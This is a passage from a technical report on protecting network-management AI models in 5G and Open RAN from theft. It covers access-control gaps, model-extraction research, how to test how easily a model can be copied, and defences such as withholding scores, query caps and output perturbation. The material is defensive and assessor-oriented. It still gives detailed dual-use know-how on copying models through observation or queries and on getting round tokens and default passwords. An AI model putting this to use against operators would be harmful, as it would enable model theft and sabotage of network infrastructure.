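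4. The consumer sends the token to the producer, which verifies it, selects a model and adds the consumer to that model's list in the ADRF.
5. The consumer obtains another token, this time for the ADRF. The ADRF checks the token and the list, and responds with the model's address.
6. The consumer downloads the model and decrypts it.

The vendor list also limits how far a model can be passed on. For example, if vendor A trains a load model and permits vendors A and B to retrieve it, vendor B's prediction function can get a token but vendor C's can't. Vendor B may also have a training function, which can pass models on to others. If that function permits retrieval by B and C, the NRF refuses it a token because C is not on A's list. 3GPP's draft of August 2023 left open whether to include this check, but the published Release 18 text, ETSI's *TS 133 501* (2024), includes it.

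The NRF can check only what vendor B's function has registered. If an engineer at vendor B copies the decrypted file and sends it to vendor C, the procedure will not prevent or reveal it.

### Gaps an assessor should check

3GPP's annex lets a producer leave its model unencrypted if the producer and the ADRF form one system, supplied by a single vendor and run inside one operator's security domain. This is presumably because a vendor doesn't need to protect a model from its own product. However, every backup of such a system may contain readable models, so the operator would do better to encrypt the models anyway.

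It is also unclear whether 3GPP makes encryption mandatory. Its text states that the model "is stored in encrypted format", then adds that the trust arrangements between the operator and its suppliers can require this. Under 3GPP's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "is" a statement of fact. Much of the annex uses the same present tense, so most implementers will probably treat encryption as compulsory, but an operator can remove the doubt by requiring it in the purchase contract.

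The contract should also cover the keys. The annex leaves the encryption method to the vendor and does not specify how keys reach consumers. If a vendor stores the keys beside the models, or builds the same key into every copy of its software, the encryption provides very little protection.

The download is probably the weakest step. The producer may send the model's address directly to the consumer, which skips the ADRF's token and its check of the list. The annex also leaves the download method to the implementer, so the product determines whether a stranger who learns the address can fetch the file and, if it is unencrypted, obtain the model.

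Finally, the producer relies on the NRF to check a consumer's vendor and cannot verify it independently. Someone who can edit the NRF's records could give a function the identity of a permitted vendor. The NRF's administrators therefore need a row in the access table, even though they never handle a model.

An assessor can check most of this on a test network with a dummy model:

- Request a token as a consumer whose vendor is not on the list.
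- Try a permitted consumer's download address from a different function.
- Remove a consumer from the model's list and request the model again.
- Restore a backup of the ADRF and look for readable model files.

The first three attempts should fail, and the backup should contain only encrypted files.

### Releases 19 and 20

Release 19 of the 3GPP specifications hardly changed the procedure. The January 2026 text of Annex X.10 differs from the Release 18 text mainly in small matters, such as the name of a service operation. Implementers still decide on the encryption method, the key distribution and the download.

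3GPP Release 19 extends the rules to other uses. Annex X.11 applies them to models that the core network's location function uses to work out where phones are. Annex X.12 covers vertical federated learning, in which companies outside the operator's network can take part.

For Release 20, 3GPP's *Study on AIML Enablement Service Security* (2026) examines a service through which applications for particular industries can retrieve, train and manage models. The February 2026 draft describes much the same problem as Key Issue 3. Authorisation is currently granted per service, which may be too coarse to stop a model leaking to clients that should not have it. One proposed solution puts a list of permitted models into the token.

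### Access control in Open RAN

Annex X.10 applies to models in the 5G core. The power-saving rApp in the worked example runs on the slow controller, where the rules come from the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body that writes the Open RAN specifications. Its *Security Update 2025* (2025) summarises these rules.

Applications and platform services must support certificate authentication, in which each side presents a signed file that proves its identity before the two exchange any data. They then communicate over an encrypted connection.

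The rules also require each vendor to sign its application and the operator's management platform, the SMO, to validate the signature. A valid signature shows that the package came from someone with the vendor's signing key and that nobody has changed it since. The vendor must also supply a signed list of the application's software components, so that the operator can look up which products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw.

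After verifying an application's identity, the platform has to determine what the application may do. O-RAN ALLIANCE requires access tokens based on OAuth 2.0, which 3GPP also uses, and applies the principle of *least privilege*, under which an application gets only the access its task needs. The O1 management interface instead uses NACM, in which administrators write access rules for groups of users.

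Someone still has to decide what each application needs, and administrators commonly record the decision in one of two ways. In *role-based* access control, an administrator defines a role, such as "load forecasting", attaches permissions to it and assigns it to applications. In *attribute-based* access control, the administrator writes a rule that compares properties of the application, the data and sometimes the circumstances. For example, a rule might let a forecasting application read a cell's load data only if the cell and the application have the same region label.

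The alliance added rules for AI in 2024. Its security group identified 39 new threats to AI in Open RAN, drawing on threat lists from OWASP and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Those lists include model stealing. The group then required authentication and authorisation for access to models, and protection of their confidentiality and integrity. The requirements also include differential privacy and adversarial training, which do nothing to stop someone copying a file. A supplier may therefore meet several of the requirements and still have done little to prevent theft.

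The group also compared its requirements with a maturity model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which has four stages: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. For most parts of Open RAN, the requirements matched the initial stage. The gaps included automated access management and secure deployment, which would help an operator keep permissions narrow and catch bad packages. The comparison covers only written requirements, so a real network may be better or worse than this result.

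### Example: load data for one region

Suppose an operator has 12,000 cells in eight regions and buys a third-party rApp to forecast load in the North region, which has 1,500 cells. The rApp has to read the load counters of those cells and save its forecasts. The next table compares two roles an administrator might assign to it. All figures are invented.

| Data or function | Broad role: "network analytics" | Narrow role: "load forecasting, North" |
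|---|---|---|
| Load counters | Read and write, 12,000 cells | Read only, 1,500 cells |
| Cell states | Read, 12,000 cells | No access |
| Handover records | Read, 12,000 cells | No access |
| Forecasts | Read and write, all rApps' | Read and write, its own |
| Model repository | Read | No access |

With the broad role, the rApp could attack the energy-saving model in every way this report covers. It could download the model file, train a surrogate on the load readings and cell states, or overwrite the readings to make the model switch off the wrong cells. An intruder who took over the rApp could do the same. With the narrow role, the rApp cannot access the file or change load readings, and it can read only one eighth as many cells.

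Administrators can have understandable reasons for choosing the broad role. Cells on North's border have neighbours in the next region, and the forecasts may be poor without them. Granting access to the whole network solves that in a minute. Adding the 40 or so neighbouring cells by name takes longer, and someone has to update the list whenever the operator builds a new site.

Attribute-based rules reduce this work. An operator with five kinds of rApp in each of eight regions would need 40 roles, but five attribute rules would be enough because each rule can compare region labels. The labels then need as much protection as the roles would, because a vendor that can edit its own application's label can give that application access to another region.

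The software that supplies the data must also enforce the restriction. If the token grants only "read load counters" and the data store checks nothing else, the rApp can read the counters for all eight regions, regardless of the role's name. This is the same problem as Key Issue 3, but with regions instead of models.

### How these controls fail

An rApp whose role is too broad can be misused without breaking any access rule. It has a genuine certificate and a valid token, so the platform approves every request. In Riggio's hypothetical example, an outsider takes over an energy rApp and needs no permissions beyond those the operator has already granted. Operators often grant access when they install an application and have little reason to review it while everything works. They could regularly compare the permissions each rApp has with those it has used in, say, the past 90 days, and remove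 the unused ones.

Default passwords can let an attacker bypass the tokens. The platform may check every request through its official interface, but the load readings and models sit in a database with its own login. Someone who can reach that database and knows the factory password can read or change its contents directly. O-RAN ALLIANCE permits passwords but asks suppliers to reduce the risk of password attacks wherever a product uses them. An assessor should therefore try the documented default login on every database and management page, including those that only maintenance staff should reach.

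A compromised supplier is harder to deal with, because the controls rely on the supplier being honest. If attackers get into a vendor's development system and add malicious code before the vendor signs the package, the signature will still be valid. The list of components may not help either, since it can reveal a vulnerable library but not a back door in the vendor's own code. In the 5G core, a compromised vendor that is on a producer's list can retrieve models through the normal procedure. A narrow role limits the damage in both networks, because the malicious code gets only the application's access.

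The breaches at SK Telecom and Virgin Media O2 show that such failures happen in practice, although neither involved a model. SK Telecom had far more reason to guard its user records than an operator has to guard an energy-saving model. O-RAN ALLIANCE also reports that successful attacks on telecoms by insiders working for nation states increased in 2024, though it names no cases. Certificates and signatures do little to stop these insiders, who have genuine credentials. Narrow roles still limit what they can access, and logs may help the operator find out afterwards what they took.

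### What an authorised application can still learn

The narrow role in the example has no access to cell states, but a sleeping cell reports no load. If a cell's readings stop at 23:15 and resume at 05:30, the forecasting rApp can infer that the cell was asleep in between. The load counters therefore contain the energy-saving model's inputs and, indirectly, most of its outputs.

If North's 1,500 cells form 500 sectors of three, readings every 15 minutes give the rApp 48,000 sector observations a day. Many will be nearly identical, but the rApp can collect them without extra effort or breaking any rule. The operator could supply hourly totals for each district instead, if those are enough for the forecasts. If the rApp needs the load of every cell, access control cannot stop it from using the same readings to train a surrogate.

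## Testing how well the model can be copied from its answers

An rApp with access to load counters can gather tens of thousands of observations a day, but that alone doesn't show that it could build a good surrogate. To find out, an operator can train surrogates on its own recorded loads and commands, then count how often they agree with the energy-saving model. The test can run on a laboratory machine, away from the live network.

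### The copying test, step by step

1. Collect pairs. Each pair consists of the load readings that the model received and the command that it gave.
2. Divide the pairs into three sets, for training, validation and final testing.
3. Train several candidate surrogates with different architectures on the training set, since a copier usually doesn't know the original's architecture.
4. Keep the candidate that agrees with the original most often on the validation set.
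5. Measure that candidate's agreement on the final test set, which has played no part in training or selection.

Gajjar and colleagues use a similar procedure without the final test set. Their algorithm keeps the same proportions of commands in the training and validation sets, stops training a candidate when its validation results stop improving, and selects the best candidate. They report the selected candidate's agreement on that same validation set, which probably slightly overstates how well it copies the model.

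Dividing the pairs at random can inflate a surrogate's score much more. The emulated rApp uses the last 12 readings from each cell, so consecutive inputs share 11 of those 12. A random division therefore puts a near-duplicate of most test inputs in the training set, and a surrogate can score well by memorising it. Dividing the pairs by date avoids this. With 40 days of data, the tester could train on the first 25, validate on the next 5 and test on the last 10. Gajjar and colleagues explain how they balanced the commands, but do not say whether they divided the pairs by date.

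The tester also has to decide what a real copier would see. A malicious rApp might read the commands directly, as Gajjar and colleagues assume, or it might see only which cells are awake. The model has six commands, but two capacity cells have only four combinations of awake and asleep, so a copier who sees only the cells' states would train the surrogate to predict those four combinations. The copier may also not know which neighbouring cells the model takes into account. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that a model's exact inputs are usually harder to infer than its possible outputs. If two observations look identical but lead to different commands, the copier is probably missing an input.

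### Choosing questions or watching

Suppose a simple model lets a cell sleep whenever its load is below some threshold between 0 and 100%. A copier who can submit any load and see the answer starts with 50%. If the model would let the cell sleep at that load, the threshold is higher, so the copier tries 75% next. Otherwise, the copier tries 25%. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers are enough to locate the threshold to within one percentage point (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8).

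A copier who can only watch has to wait for suitable loads to occur. If loads were random and evenly spread, it would take about 200 observations for the nearest loads on either side of the threshold to be, on average, one point apart. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, for a tolerated error ε, the number of chosen queries grows roughly as log(1/ε) and the number of passive observations as 1/ε. Making the copy ten times more precise therefore takes three or four more queries, but ten times as many observations.

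In the power-saving experiment, the malicious application has to copy the model by observation because it may not query it. Gajjar and colleagues list this constraint in slides about the study.

Watching is much less of a handicap if the model gives exact numerical outputs. Take a linear load forecaster with d inputs:

forecast = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

It has d + 1 unknown numbers, the d weights and the constant b, and each observed forecast gives one equation. With d + 1 independent equations, the copier can solve for all of them. For example, suppose a forecaster uses the current load and the load an hour ago:

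| Current load | Load an hour ago | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 21 |
| 30 | 10 | 29 |
| 30 | 20 | 30 |

Between the first two rows, the current load rises by 10 and the forecast by 8, so the first weight is 0.8. The last two rows give a second weight of 0.1, and the constant must then be 4. The copier has recovered the whole model from three observations, without needing to choose any of them. A linear forecaster with 36 inputs would need 37 observations, which one sector supplies in a little over nine hours at 15-minute intervals. In practice it would probably take longer, because loads change slowly, which makes successive equations nearly the same, and any rounding in the forecasts then causes large errors in the weights.

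The modern study of extraction began with this method, which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* against the kind of models that Amazon and other companies offered online. Those services returned precise confidence scores with each answer. For logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum like the one above into a probability, the researchers needed 41 queries on average to reproduce a model's answers on every input they tested. For small neural networks with 20 hidden units, they needed 5,410 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement. When a service returned answers without scores, some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

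The power-saving rApp returns only a command, which makes it harder to copy than a model that also gives scores. An attacker would probably need fewer observations to copy an energy-saving system that publishes numerical load forecasts, especially if the forecasting model is simple.

### Doing the task well and repeating the mistakes

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two aims in copying a model. *Accuracy* means giving the right answer, and *fidelity* means giving the same answer as the original, even when the original is wrong. Suppose an energy-saving model wrongly puts both capacity cells to sleep on public-holiday evenings. A rival vendor would prefer a copy without this fault, but a saboteur would want the copy to have it too, because a copy that repeats the original's mistakes better predicts which false inputs will fool the original.

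A surrogate can be more accurate than the original and still agree poorly with it, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. The tester should therefore measure agreement with the original separately from the quality of the surrogate's decisions.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested how closely a trained copy can match the original. They repeatedly copied a model that classifies pictures of clothing, using the same training data each time but different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Agreement with the original was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, but only 60.2% on pictures made of random pixels. Even when a copy used the original's starting weights and training order, agreement on the ordinary pictures rose only to 93.7%. Copies trained this way can match the original closely on familiar inputs but diverge on unusual ones, because the training data does not constrain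 their answers there.

An energy-saving model should be easier to copy than an image classifier because it has far fewer inputs and most days are similar. However, the surrogate may still match the model less closely on inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as data from an unusually busy evening.

### How well the power-saving rApp was copied

Gajjar and colleagues trained surrogates of five different architectures on the power-saving rApp's inputs and commands, using load data from their 40-day, city-scale dataset. The last column of the next table expresses their agreement figures as disagreements per day for one sector, assuming one command every 15 minutes.

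| Surrogate | Architecture | Agreement | Disagreements per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Same as the original | 99.79% | 0.2 |
| ResNet | Deep image-recognition network | 99.75% | 0.2 |
| MobileNet | Lightweight image-recognition network | 99.59% | 0.4 |
| DenseNet | Deep, densely connected image-recognition network | 99.39% | 0.6 |
| 1L | Single layer | 84.50% | 14.9 |

The base surrogate is a best case for the copier because it uses the original's architecture, which a copier would not normally know. But ResNet does almost as well without that knowledge, so keeping the architecture secret gives this model hardly any protection. The single layer's poor result suggests that the model's policy is too complicated to reproduce with a single weighting of the loads, but a copier can easily find a network that works by trying several standard ones.

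Gajjar and colleagues do not say how many pairs were in the rApp's cloning set. Forty days provide 3,840 readings per cell, so one sector could have supplied almost 3,840 pairs and a whole city many times more. The 500 rApp predictions they mention were used to compute perturbations for the evasion attack, so an assessor should not quote 500 as the number of pairs needed to copy the model.

They report how many examples were used to copy two other models, both xApps that detect radio interference. With 3,000 spectrograms (pictures of a radio signal), the best surrogate reached 99.6% agreement. For a version that uses four radio measurements, such as signal quality and throughput, 1,455 records were enough to reach 97.7% agreement. These models choose between only two answers, so the figures are at most a rough guide to how many pairs a six-command model would need.

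An operator can fill this gap with its own data by training surrogates on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs and plotting agreement against the number of pairs. If agreement levels off at 500, even a brief leak of data is serious. If it is still rising at 4,000, limiting how much data any one application can collect may be worthwhile.

### Easy guesses and rare busy hours

The 99.8% agreement may be partly due to the repetitiveness of the task. For the two xApps, the test data contained equal numbers of both answers, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Gajjar and colleagues do not report what share of the test data each of the rApp's six commands made up. The next table shows an invented day in the residential sector used earlier, with one command every 15 minutes.

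| Period | Command | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00–07:00 | Deactivate both | 24 |
| 07:00–18:00 | Activate capacity cell 1 | 44 |
| 18:00–19:00 | Activate capacity cell 2 | 4 |
| 19:00–23:00 | Activate both | 16 |
| 23:00–01:00 | Deactivate capacity cell 2 | 8 |

Always guessing "activate capacity cell 1" would be right 44 times out of 96, or 46% of the time. Guessing that the model will repeat its previous command would be right 91 times out of 96, or 95% of the time, because the command changes only five times a day. This second guess doesn't use the load readings at all, so a surrogate that scored 95% on such data might have learned very little.

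The real rApp's best surrogates probably learned much more than that. A single-layer network can learn to give the same command every time, so after training it should do at least as well as the best constant guess. It scored 84.5%, which suggests that the most common command made up no more than about 84.5% of the validation set. The other surrogates scored 99% or more, well above what a constant guess would achieve. On the invented day, a surrogate with 99.79% agreement would match at least 96% of the command changes, even if all its errors occurred at those moments.

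High overall agreement can hide poor agreement during rare busy hours. Suppose the test set has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 come from evenings with a football final or a storm that keeps everyone at home. Agreement of 99.79% would mean 21 disagreements. If all 21 fell on those evenings, the surrogate would match the original on only 79 of the 100 inputs. Gajjar and colleagues do not break down agreement by hour or by command. Their result shows that a surrogate can learn the model's routine policy, but not how well it behaves when a wrong command would do the most harm.

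Keeping the commands in the same proportions in both sets ensures that rare commands appear in the validation set, but common commands still dominate the average agreement. The tester should report agreement separately for each command, for inputs where the command changes, and for the busiest 1% of inputs.

A small number of busy-hour inputs can't show that the surrogate rarely disagrees with the model, however. If the two agree on all 60 independent inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 independent inputs with no disagreements. Readings taken 15 minutes apart on the same evening are far from independent, so the tester needs inputs from many different busy evenings or sectors.

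### How long a copier has to watch

One sector with a command every 15 minutes produces 96 pairs a day. A copier who needs 500 pairs and sees only that sector has to watch for more than five days. One who sees 100 sectors gets 100 pairs every 15 minutes and has 500 after 75 minutes. The next table shows the same calculation for the 500 sectors in the North region from the earlier example.

| Pairs needed | 1 sector | 100 sectors | 500 sectors |
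|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 days | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 3,000 | 31 days | 7.5 hours | 90 minutes |
| 50,000 | 521 days | 5.2 days | 25 hours |

These times assume that the same model controls every sector. If the operator trains a separate model for each, the copier can't simply combine the pairs. The times also assume that the copier already has enough past readings to fill the model's input. With 12 readings per cell at 15-minute intervals, a copier who sees only new data has no complete input until the twelfth reading, so collecting 500 pairs from 100 sectors takes four hours.

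The short times in the table are also misleading about what a copier can learn. If someone collects 500 pairs between 03:00 and 04:15, the command in nearly all of them may be "deactivate both". Watching more sectors adds different neighbourhoods but not different times of day. A copier needs at least a full day to see the usual commands, a week to see both working days and weekends, and perhaps months to see enough exceptional evenings. An rApp that can read 40 days of stored counters and cell states could avoid this wait by copying them all at once.

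If an operator cuts an rApp's access from 500 sectors to 5, the rApp takes 100 times longer to collect the same number of pairs. However, an rApp usually stays installed for months or years, and five sectors producing a total of 480 pairs a day would still yield 43,200 pairs in 90 days.

A copier may also succeed with commands for only some of the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues tested a training method that combines a few answers from the original with many inputs for which the copier has no answer. On a standard set of house-number photographs, 250 answers gave a copy that was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original. Ordinary training with 4,000 answers reached only 94.3%. A similar method might help an rApp that sees every load reading but only occasionally learns the cells' states. However, the method relies partly on altering images in ways that leave their meaning unchanged,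 and it isn't obvious how to do the same with load readings.

### Recovering the weights themselves

Some researchers try to calculate a network's weights from its answers instead of training a look-alike. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As an input changes gradually, the network's output follows a straight line that bends wherever a unit switches on or off. An attacker can work out the weights that feed into each unit by finding these bends and measuring how the slope changes. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, using precise output scores.

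Attackers can now copy some deeper networks from their final answers alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits or clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Random inputs are a much stricter test than ordinary data, where a trained look-alike does best.

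Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for the convolutional layers of networks with pooling, the same general type as the power-saving model. Because a convolutional filter covers only a small part of the input at a time, the pattern of zero and non-zero weights reveals the size of the filters and how they move across the input. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every model they tested, whether they used the model's scores or only its final answers.

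*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes an earlier claim that an attacker who sees only a model's final answers can always copy it in a reasonable number of steps. Some units practically never switch, so they produce no bend for the attacker to find. If a unit truly never switches, no number of queries will reveal its exact weights. But the paper also describes how to build a substitute that almost always gives the same outputs, which would be enough for most thieves.

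These attacks don't help someone who can only watch the model, because they need inputs placed very precisely around each bend, and a load counter records only the traffic that happens to occur. Ito and colleagues list unrestricted inputs and high-precision calculation among their assumptions. The risk comes from people who can run the model on their own inputs, such as a maintenance engineer with a test interface. A prospective customer who borrows a sealed trial version from a vendor may also be able to copy the model, even without opening the file.

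### What a copy is worth

A thief who successfully copies the model gets its policy, meaning the command it would give for a particular set of loads, but not the training data or the process that produced the model. When the operator adds cells or traffic patterns change, its engineers can retrain the original, while the copy gradually becomes outdated. The thief then has to observe the new version and copy it again, or find another way to update the copy.

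Even the savings on development may be smaller than they appear. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers often exaggerate the threat, since a copier can face costs similar to the original developer's. In their experiments, the copier's success depended mainly on having data like the original's training data, and much less on clever queries. A copier with such data needed the original model for little more than labeling it. They estimate that buying labels for a standard set of 60,000 pictures costs $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that starts with no data and sends 20 million artificial queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012.

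This objection is weaker for an energy-saving model. An rApp that is allowed to read load counters already has the right data, and each new command adds a label without extra work. Those labels may also be hard to obtain any other way. A person can label a picture by looking at it, but deciding whether a cell should sleep requires knowing how users would fare without it. A vendor might need a good simulator or trials on a live network to find out.

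A rival vendor could still write a simple threshold rule for free, so the copy is valuable only to the extent that it saves more electricity or avoids more overloads than such a rule. The operator can estimate this difference by running the copy and the rule on the same recorded loads, and could also use the result in a contract or an insurance claim.

The policy may not suit another network. Suppose the original model controls cells that all have 100 resource blocks. With the coverage cell at 30% load and one capacity cell at 40%, it can safely put the capacity cell to sleep, because the coverage cell's load rises only to 70%. In another network, the capacity cell has 200 blocks, so 40% means 80 blocks in use. Putting it to sleep would raise demand on the coverage cell to 110 blocks, but that cell has only 100. The thief would have to convert the inputs or retrain the surrogate, and would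 need the other network's data to check the result.

A saboteur doesn't have this problem, because the copied model and the target are in the same network. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that an attacker can analyse an extracted model offline, where the original's access controls and usage limits don't apply. A surrogate that would make a poor commercial product elsewhere could still be very useful for planning an attack on the operator it came from.

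### The dispute over language models

The best-known dispute over copying in 2026 concerns the distillation of large language models, or training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models to build a competitor. Distillation is a standard technique that developers also use legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model. In their terms of service, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

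This is extraction on a very large scale. A company that distils a language model can choose its questions, and each answer may contain hundreds of words of explanation. The energy-saving model answers only with one of six commands, which conveys at most 2.6 bits, so a sector's 96 commands a day convey at most 31 bytes. The energy-saving model is still far easier to copy, because its policy is much simpler.

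The copiers also have different goals. A company building a rival language model wants general ability and has no reason to reproduce the original's errors, whereas a saboteur in a mobile network wants a surrogate that fails exactly where the original does. A language-model provider can at least look for suspicious accounts and unusual volumes of questions, but an rApp that copies an energy-saving model by watching it gives no such signs.

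## Limiting and perturbing what the model reveals

An operator can influence how much someone copying its model learns from each output. Leaving out information that nobody needs has the fewest drawbacks, while giving deliberately wrong outputs has the most. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) divides protections against model stealing into those that enhance the model and those that work with any model. Most ways of limiting or altering outputs work with any model, so an operator can use them without retraining.

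### Returning only the command

The energy-saving model computes a score for each of its six commands and selects the highest. Suppose it gives 0.52 to "deactivate both" and 0.46 to "deactivate capacity cell 2". A copier who sees these scores learns that the loads are close to a point where the command changes, which the command alone would not reveal. If no other application uses the scores, the operator loses nothing by removing them, but should also remove them from logs and diagnostic pages.

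The benefit of withholding scores depends on how many different outputs the model has and how many queries the copier can make. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) copied a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Their surrogate reached 78% agreement after 4,800 queries with scores, but needed 19,200 without them. With more queries, the gap can almost disappear. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) gave their copier 50,000 queries on the same set of photographs, and withholding the scores lowered the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. For a model that distinguishes 200 species of bird, the loss was as much as 23.4 points. An energy-saving model with six commands is more like the ten-category model, so withholding its scores would mainly delay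 a copier.

Gajjar and colleagues copied the power-saving rApp using only its commands, and their best surrogate agreed with it 99.8% of the time. Habler and colleagues were more optimistic about hiding a model's scores in their 2022 threat analysis of Open RAN. They rated the effectiveness of extraction at 0.5 out of 1 when the attacker sees the scores, and 0.3 when the attacker sees only the decisions. An assessor who follows their method should replace the 0.3 with a much higher rating for a model this simple.

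### Rounding and explanations

Rounding is the equivalent for models that output numbers. The linear load forecaster in the previous section predicted 21, 29 and 30, from which a copier could calculate its weights of 0.8 and 0.1 and its constant of 4. Rounded to the nearest 5, the forecasts become 20, 30 and 30. The same calculation gives weights of 1 and 0 and a constant of 0, which is a poor copy.

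However, a copier with a few hundred forecasts can fit a line through them instead of solving for the weights exactly. Rounding to the nearest 5 moves each forecast up or down by at most 2.5 points, so most of the error cancels out. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that rounding and similar defences only slightly delay a copier. For models with more detailed outputs, *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) recommends returning less detail, for example a similarity score instead of the long list of numbers behind it.

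Explanations can reveal much more than scores. Engineers use them to see why a model gave a particular output, and an explanation usually rates how much each input contributed. For a linear forecaster with 36 inputs, a list of how much each input affects the forecast is the list of weights. A copier who also sees the inputs and the forecast can calculate the constant, and has the whole model after one response instead of 37. For a neural network, such a list is accurate only near the loads it explains, but it still reveals far more than a response that gives only one of six commands.

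Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, studies this problem in electricity networks and finds that explanations can make both extraction and evasion easier. Operators may not be free to stop producing explanations, however. Sánchez Collado points out that the EU's AI Act emphasises transparency for high-risk AI, including in critical infrastructure, so outside auditors and system integrators may see the explanations. An operator could show them to an auditor in a supervised session rather than write them to a data store that rApps can read. This won't help once an attacker has a good surrogate, because the attacker can run the same explanation software on it.

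### Capping queries

A cap limits how many answers one user can request. In Lee and colleagues' photograph experiment, copying the model took 4,800 queries with scores and 19,200 without, so a cap of 100 queries a day would stretch the copying to 48 days with scores and 192 days without. A cap and a ban on scores therefore work much better together than either does alone. A copier with several accounts can get round a cap, though this is harder on an Open RAN controller, where each application has its own certificate.

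A provider can require more computation from users instead of refusing their queries. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes *proof-of-work* schemes, which make the user's computer do some calculation before it receives an answer. The answers stay accurate, so an honest user loses only computing time.

Neither method affects an rApp that copies the energy-saving model by watching it, because it sends no queries.

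### Random noise and how copiers remove it

Suppose an interface says whether a cell should be awake or asleep, and the operator has it give the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random. A copier can submit the same loads five times and take the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five answers are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

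| Times asked | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% |

This noise can harm honest users more than copiers, because an honest user who queries the model once has a one-in-five chance of getting a wrong answer.

The operator can prevent this kind of averaging by fixing the noise for each input. The software uses the input and a secret key to determine whether to give a wrong answer, so a copier who submits the same loads again always gets the same answer, right or wrong.

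Fixed noise gives an energy-saving model little protection, because the model's 36 or more input readings hardly ever repeat exactly. Two Tuesday evenings may be almost identical, but the software calculates the noise for each separately. A surrogate trained on many such evenings learns the most common command, which is usually the right one, so training averages out the noise without any repeated queries.

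Lee and colleagues' results for handwritten digits show this effect. With one kind of random noise added to the scores, the original label still had the highest score 88% of the time. A surrogate trained on these noisy scores agreed with the original model 93% of the time, the same as a surrogate trained without noise. Copying can also work despite noise when the model returns only a category, without scores. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests several extraction methods on such models when they give a wrong category 10% of the time. The paper's own method still performed best, and the paper concludes that extraction is hard to prevent even with a defence that makes the model less useful.

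Averaging n independent answers to the same query divides the typical error in a numerical output by √n. If the noise in a load forecast has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, someone copying the model needs about 96 answers to get within one point of the true forecast with 95% confidence, since (1.96 × 5 / 1)² ≈ 96. A cap of 100 queries a day would limit them to about one forecast of that accuracy per day.

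*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to choose the amount of noise. It adds independent noise to a classifier's raw scores and proves how many queries a copier needs to recover the clean scores for one input. It scales the noise to the typical gap between the two highest scores, because the same noise changes more answers when that gap is small. A fitted curve predicts how usefulness falls as noise rises. Fitted separately to each model, in more than thirty combinations of models and datasets, the curve had an average error between 0.6% and 1.4%. An operator could use such a curve to set the noise without testing every level. But a copier doesn't have to clean each output before training on it, so the number of queries needed to recover clean scores may overstate the number needed to train a good surrogate.

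### Altering outputs to mislead a learner

Researchers have tried to choose errors that harm a copier more than random noise does. If y is the model's true output and ỹ is the altered one, the operator wants to

maximise E(ỹ), subject to L(ỹ) ≤ B.

E is the error of a surrogate trained on the altered outputs, L is the honest user's loss, and B is the largest loss the operator will accept. Calculating E exactly would require knowing how the copier trains the surrogate, so every practical defence has to approximate it. The defence also works only if honest users and copiers use the outputs differently. For example, a customer of a photo-labelling service may read only the top label, while a copier trains on all the scores. Distorting the scores while keeping the same top label then harms the copier but not the customer.

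Lee and colleagues built an early defence on this difference. They add a final layer, called *reverse sigmoid*, which lowers high scores and raises low ones:

ỹ = α[y − β(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)].

Here s is the S-shaped sigmoid function, β sets the size of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α makes the scores add up to 1 again. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.2, a model with two possible answers returns 0.79 whether the true score is 0.85 or 0.999. The top answer stays the same, but someone copying the model can't tell which of the two was the true score.

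The next table gives their results after 19,200 queries. The last column is the share of inputs on which the protected model still gave the original label.

| Task | Surrogate's agreement, no defence | Surrogate's agreement, with defence | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93% | 68% | 99% |
| Clothing | 95% | 70% | 99% |
| Photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 82% | 40% | 85% |
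| Photographs, 100 categories | 48% | 2% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 84% | 60% | 100% |

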